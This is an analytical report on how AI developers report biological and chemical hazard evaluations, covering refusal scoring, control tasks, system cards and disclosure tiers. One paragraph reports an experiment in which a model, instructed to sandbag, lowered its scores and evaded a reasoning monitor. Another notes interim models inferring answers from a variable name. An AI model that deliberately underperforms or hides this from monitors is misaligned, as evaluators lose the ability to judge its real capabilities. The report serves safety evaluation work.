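| Rule-in and rule-out results | The scores that would indicate presence or absence of the capability, and when the developer chose them | Whether the developer fitted the conclusion to the result |

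STREAM also asks what evidence would have changed the developer's overall conclusion, and for predictions about near-term performance.

The standard covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can comply even if its evaluations are highly flawed, as long as it gives reviewers enough information to find the flaws. The standard's first version also leaves out red-teaming and human uplift trials, although Anthropic bases its judgment on novel weapons mainly on red-teaming.

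The checklist has no item for control tasks. Its closest item covers alternative conditions, which change the safeguards or tools but keep the questions the same. A developer could earn full marks without reporting whether the model also fails harmless tasks of the same kind. One more criterion would fix this by having developers report scores and refusal counts on a control task and explain how closely that task matches the hazardous one.

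### Three reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which all three predate. For 16 of the 23 criteria counted, at least one report gave the minimum information about one or more tests.

The reports documented individual tests less well. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partially, and the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. No report included an example question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. Without the elicitation details, readers can't check whether a low score reflects a real limit of the model, and without the conditions, they can't tell what score would have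 worried the developer.

OpenAI's o3 report gave results only for a single-answer version of SecureBio's virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested the two models in its recommended format, which requires selecting every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone forecasting from the single-answer scores alone would have missed this improvement and concluded that progress had stopped.

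The Gemini report gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The virology comparison is biased in the model's favor, though, because the experts took the harder version of that test.

Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, so the average report was probably worse. Scoring the reports took some judgment. The researchers' impression is that reporting has since become more detailed.

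### CB-1, CB-2 and OpenAI's equivalents

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with a basic technical background and covers help with making, obtaining and deploying known weapons. A model can cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, by replacing experts or by meaningfully speeding up their work. Anthropic treats novel weapons as a separate threat model in its risk report, which covers all its models.

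OpenAI makes a similar distinction. A model reaches its High threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

Suitable controls for the CB-1 level include ordinary laboratory troubleshooting and trials in which novices carry out harmless procedures. For the CB-2 level, evaluators need original design problems with harmless targets, because a model could recall every standard protocol and still produce no good new ideas.

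When Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, it called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models. Its current policy puts less emphasis on binary rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An overall assessment can take more evidence into account, but it is harder for outsiders to tell what result would have changed it.

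### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives unusually useful refusal figures. OpenAI treats Astra as High, but not Critical, in biology and chemistry. For the four tests related to the High threshold, it reports both the lower bound described earlier, which counts refusals as failures, and the upper bound, which counts them as successes.

| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | Threshold |
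|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Whether Astra reaches the 80% threshold on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra therefore got 86% of the 44 questions it answered right. A reader who saw only the 63.3% score would place the model well below the threshold, when it is probably above it.

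On published protocols, Astra scores below the threshold even if every refusal counts as a success, so refusals can't explain the shortfall. The shortfall is still uncertain. With 108 questions, the margin of error on the score that counts refusals as successes is about 9 points, just enough to reach the threshold, and the threshold is based on only 19 scientists.

Scores that count refusals as successes are poor evidence of progress from one model to the next. Suppose two models both answer 80% of attempted questions correctly. If one refuses 5% of the questions and the other refuses 30%, their adjusted scores are 81% and 86%, so the more cautious model looks more capable. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and attributes very large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to safety training. SecureBio's outside results, which appear in the same card, exclude refused questions, so readers have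 to check which rule applies before comparing any two figures.

Of these four tests, the one on published protocols is closest to a control task, because it covers ordinary laboratory work. Astra did worse relative to experts on this test than on the virology test, but the two tests use different formats and different experts, so the comparison can't establish that Astra is particularly strong in virology.

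For the Critical threshold, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra. In one new test, the model has to predict how mutations change the function of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test of virus–host interactions, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. On a third test, about viruses that infect bacteria, the helpful-only version did slightly better than Astra, but both missed the threshold. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain these low scores.

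General weakness remains a likely explanation for the model's failure on these tests. All three require the model to predict unpublished laboratory measurements, and a model that is bad at this with harmless proteins will be bad at it with dangerous ones. OpenAI argues that failure on such constrained tasks may indicate limited ability at open-ended design. That is reasonable, but the next model may not have the same weakness. The thresholds are also preliminary. OpenAI set them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says they were difficult to set.

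A fourth result shows that a very low score can be misleading. In a protein-binding test, each task offers five candidates, exactly one of which binds. Both versions of Astra scored 0.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, although picking one candidate at random should be right 20% of the time. OpenAI had not told the models how many candidates bind, so Astra may have lost marks by naming several. Some interim versions worked out the number from the name of a software variable, which is one reason OpenAI is retiring the test.

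SecureBio's results include a rough comparison between harmless and hazardous agent work. On six tasks that involved rebuilding published biological AI models from their papers, helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69%. On a DNA-screening task with clear potential for misuse, the helpful-only versions of the two models scored 0.728 and 0.726. General skill at computational biology seems to have improved without a matching gain on the hazardous task. However, the tasks aren't matched, and SecureBio also recorded its first response with full marks on both criteria of the hazardous task.

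The card does less to rule out sandbagging than any other explanation. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately missed questions when Astra was told to evade it, but nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. A check for below-chance scores would also miss the sandbagging, because 68.9% is far above chance. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but provides no evidence that it did so on the other tests.

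### Anthropic's 2026 system cards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic gives Fable additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and other dual-use fields. Any difference between their scores on a hazardous task would therefore measure the effect of those safeguards, and only a score from Mythos or a helpful-only version could support a claim about the model's capability.

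Anthropic says its helpful-only version refused or underperformed on only a small fraction of the biology tasks, which is too vague for a reader to calculate bounds. On a 10-task test, one refusal moves the upper bound by 10 percentage points.

Anthropic had used a broader check for Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company drew 1,000 random transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had another model grade them for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. The sample mixed two partly trained versions, the final model and a helpful-only version. Readers need the refusal rate for each version and each test, because the helpful-only version should refuse far less than the others, and they could learn little about any one version from a single rate for the whole sample.

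Anthropic often assesses its less capable models by comparing them with more capable ones. It concluded overall that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and it made a similar comparison for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer can use such a comparison to extend an existing risk judgment to a weaker model, but only if hazardous ability closely follows general ability. A model with lower general scores could still contain more knowledge about one hazard because its training data differed. Testing both models on the same hazardous and control tasks would reveal such a difference.

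### Why the absolute level still matters

The harm an attacker can cause with a model depends on what the model can do in absolute terms, regardless of why it can do it. A model with no residual (a hazardous score exactly as high as its general capability predicts) can therefore still be dangerous.

Suppose the line fitted earlier, hazardous = 5 + 0.8 × general, still holds, and a developer considers any hazardous score above 70 unacceptable without strong safeguards. A model with a general score of 90 and a hazardous score of 77 is over the limit, even though its residual is zero. Another model, with a general score of 30 and a hazardous score of 44, has unusual hazardous skill for its general level, with a residual of +15, but is still under the limit.

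*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. A laboratory already has many rungs, a novice has few, and a model may supply some of the missing ones. If the added rungs put a harmful outcome within reach, it doesn't matter whether they came from general reasoning or specialist knowledge.

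This objection is correct about decisions on current models. Those decisions should depend on the absolute score, and a developer would be seriously mistaken to cite a small residual as proof of safety. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in biological and chemical risk, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

An absolute score doesn't directly measure harm either. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. If one person in ten could do it with only the internet, about one in three could with the model. Yet the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that model access had no significant effect on completing a multi-step procedure.

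Separating the causes of a score also tests whether a low score supports a rule-out claim, and shows whether safety depends on the model's limits or its safeguards.

The cause also changes the forecast. Suppose general scores rise by one point a month. A model with a general score of 60 and no residual has a hazardous score of 53, and its successors would reach 70 in about 21 months. Model M from the earlier example has a general score of 70 but a hazardous score of 45, 16 points below the line. If that gap persisted, M's successors would need a general score of 101 to reach a hazardous score of 70, which is above the top of the scale. If new training data closed the gap, they would need a general score of 81, which they would reach in about 11 months. These forecasts assume that the line stays straight and progress stays steady, so they are better for deciding when to test again than for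 predicting exactly when a model will reach 70.

### What each explanation means for a decision

Suppose three models each score 25% on a sound hazardous test, and the developer's threshold is 60%.

The first model also fails the harmless controls, even with good elicitation. The developer can reasonably release it without special biological safeguards if other evidence supports this, but should plan for more capable successors. In the forecast above, an average successor would cross the limit in 21 months, while one that scored 6 points above the line would cross in 14. If safeguards take six months to build, the developer should start work by month 8. It should also retest after any large general improvement, including better software or more computing power.

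The second model passes the controls and refuses nothing, but still fails the hazardous items. The developer needs to find out what the model lacks. If filtering removed the relevant facts, the developer should repeat the test with web search and supplied documents. If it also plans to publish the weights, it should repeat the test after further training. It should retest whenever it adds training data, even if general scores haven't changed. A specific gap can justify lighter safeguards than the model's general ability would suggest, but only while the conditions that produced the gap last.

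The third model refuses most of the hazardous items, so its 25% score can't support a rule-out claim. The developer should use the corrected helpful-only score or, if that isn't available, the upper bound. If that figure is above 60%, the model is hazardous and the case for release depends on the safeguards. The developer then has to test how well the safeguards resist attack and keep the weights secure.

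SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a case of this kind. The testers worked with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The version intended for release still refused the DNA-screening task, while the helpful-only version achieved the highest score SecureBio had seen. Testing only the release version would have led to a serious underestimate of the model's capability. The refusals are evidence about the safeguards, but that evidence was mixed. After the limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of the high-risk prompts in *BioTIER*, though it correctly answered 99% of the safe ones.

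Many models will fit more than one description. A developer that can't tell which is correct should act on the most dangerous one that the evidence still allows. This can block legitimate researchers with unnecessary safeguards. Running a set of harmless control tasks is a smaller burden and may show that the safeguards aren't needed.

### NTI's working group

Even a complete report can't show that a test measures the right thing. In August 2026, the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) set out a programme of work on this problem in *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*. NTI convenes the group with Concordia AI, with technical input from SecureBio. The participants' organisations develop or run biological evaluations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

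The group accepts a low score as evidence for a rule-out claim only if the test was sensitive to the capability and the elicitation was adequate. It also treats capability tests and safeguard tests as separate kinds of evidence.

Its first line of work is on whether results from different evaluators are comparable. SecureBio's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show why this is needed. In the model's own report, it recovered 82% of the published performance of the biological AI tools, but the figure in the Astra card is 69%. The card's figure covers six tasks that Astra also attempted, so a different selection of tasks may explain the gap. Comparing Astra's 83% with the earlier 82% would suggest almost no progress, but the gain on the same tasks is 14 points.

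Other work will examine whether proxy tasks measure the intended capability, whether scores are reliable across repeated runs and graders, and how test scores relate to uplift trials. The group also plans an exercise in which participants use the same finding to make decisions about safeguards and release. If they disagree, the exercise should show whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different threats or have different decision rules.

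The programme is a plan and has no findings yet. Participants may discuss only public information and may not exchange private test items or results. They can therefore agree on how to match a hazardous task with a control, but as a group they can't inspect the private pairs of tasks on which a developer's claim rests. The programme also won't certify evaluations or audit companies.

### How much to publish

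The details that would let outsiders check a test can also help an attacker. A hazardous question may point an attacker to a useful line of research, and a full account of elicitation may show them how to draw more capability out of a model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three levels. It recommends that developers generally publish the research question, broad method, main findings, limitations and an example task with any hazardous content removed. They should share complete threat models, detailed methods and in-depth analysis only with trusted experts. Specific model vulnerabilities and private datasets should stay with those responsible for reducing the risk, such as the developer or a government agency.

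The Forum and STREAM differ most on elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues want prompts, tools and resource limits in the public report, while the Forum puts most such details in the trusted tier. The Forum notes that many experts favour publishing them, but its members did not reach a consensus. STREAM offers a workable compromise in which the developer gives sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. The statement's reliability depends on how much the reviewer can see, so for a rule-out claim the reviewer should see the failed transcripts and the closest control tasks, as well as a description of the method.

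Some experts cited by the Frontier Model Forum argue that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a capability. Such a claim needs more scrutiny, and the details are less dangerous if it is true. But if the claim is wrong, the developer may have published a guide to a capability that it failed to detect. The policy would also skew the public record, because detailed reports would mostly cover models found to lack the capability, with only brief summaries for the most capable models.

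Much of the information needed to interpret a low score carries little of this risk. Developers have good security reasons to withhold hazardous questions, but they can publish total refusals, token limits, the number of crashed runs, and scores on general reasoning and mainstream science without revealing any hazardous content. Security is therefore a poor reason to omit how many hazardous questions the model refused. Developers can also say whether they ran a helpful-only version and how it performed on harmless tasks.
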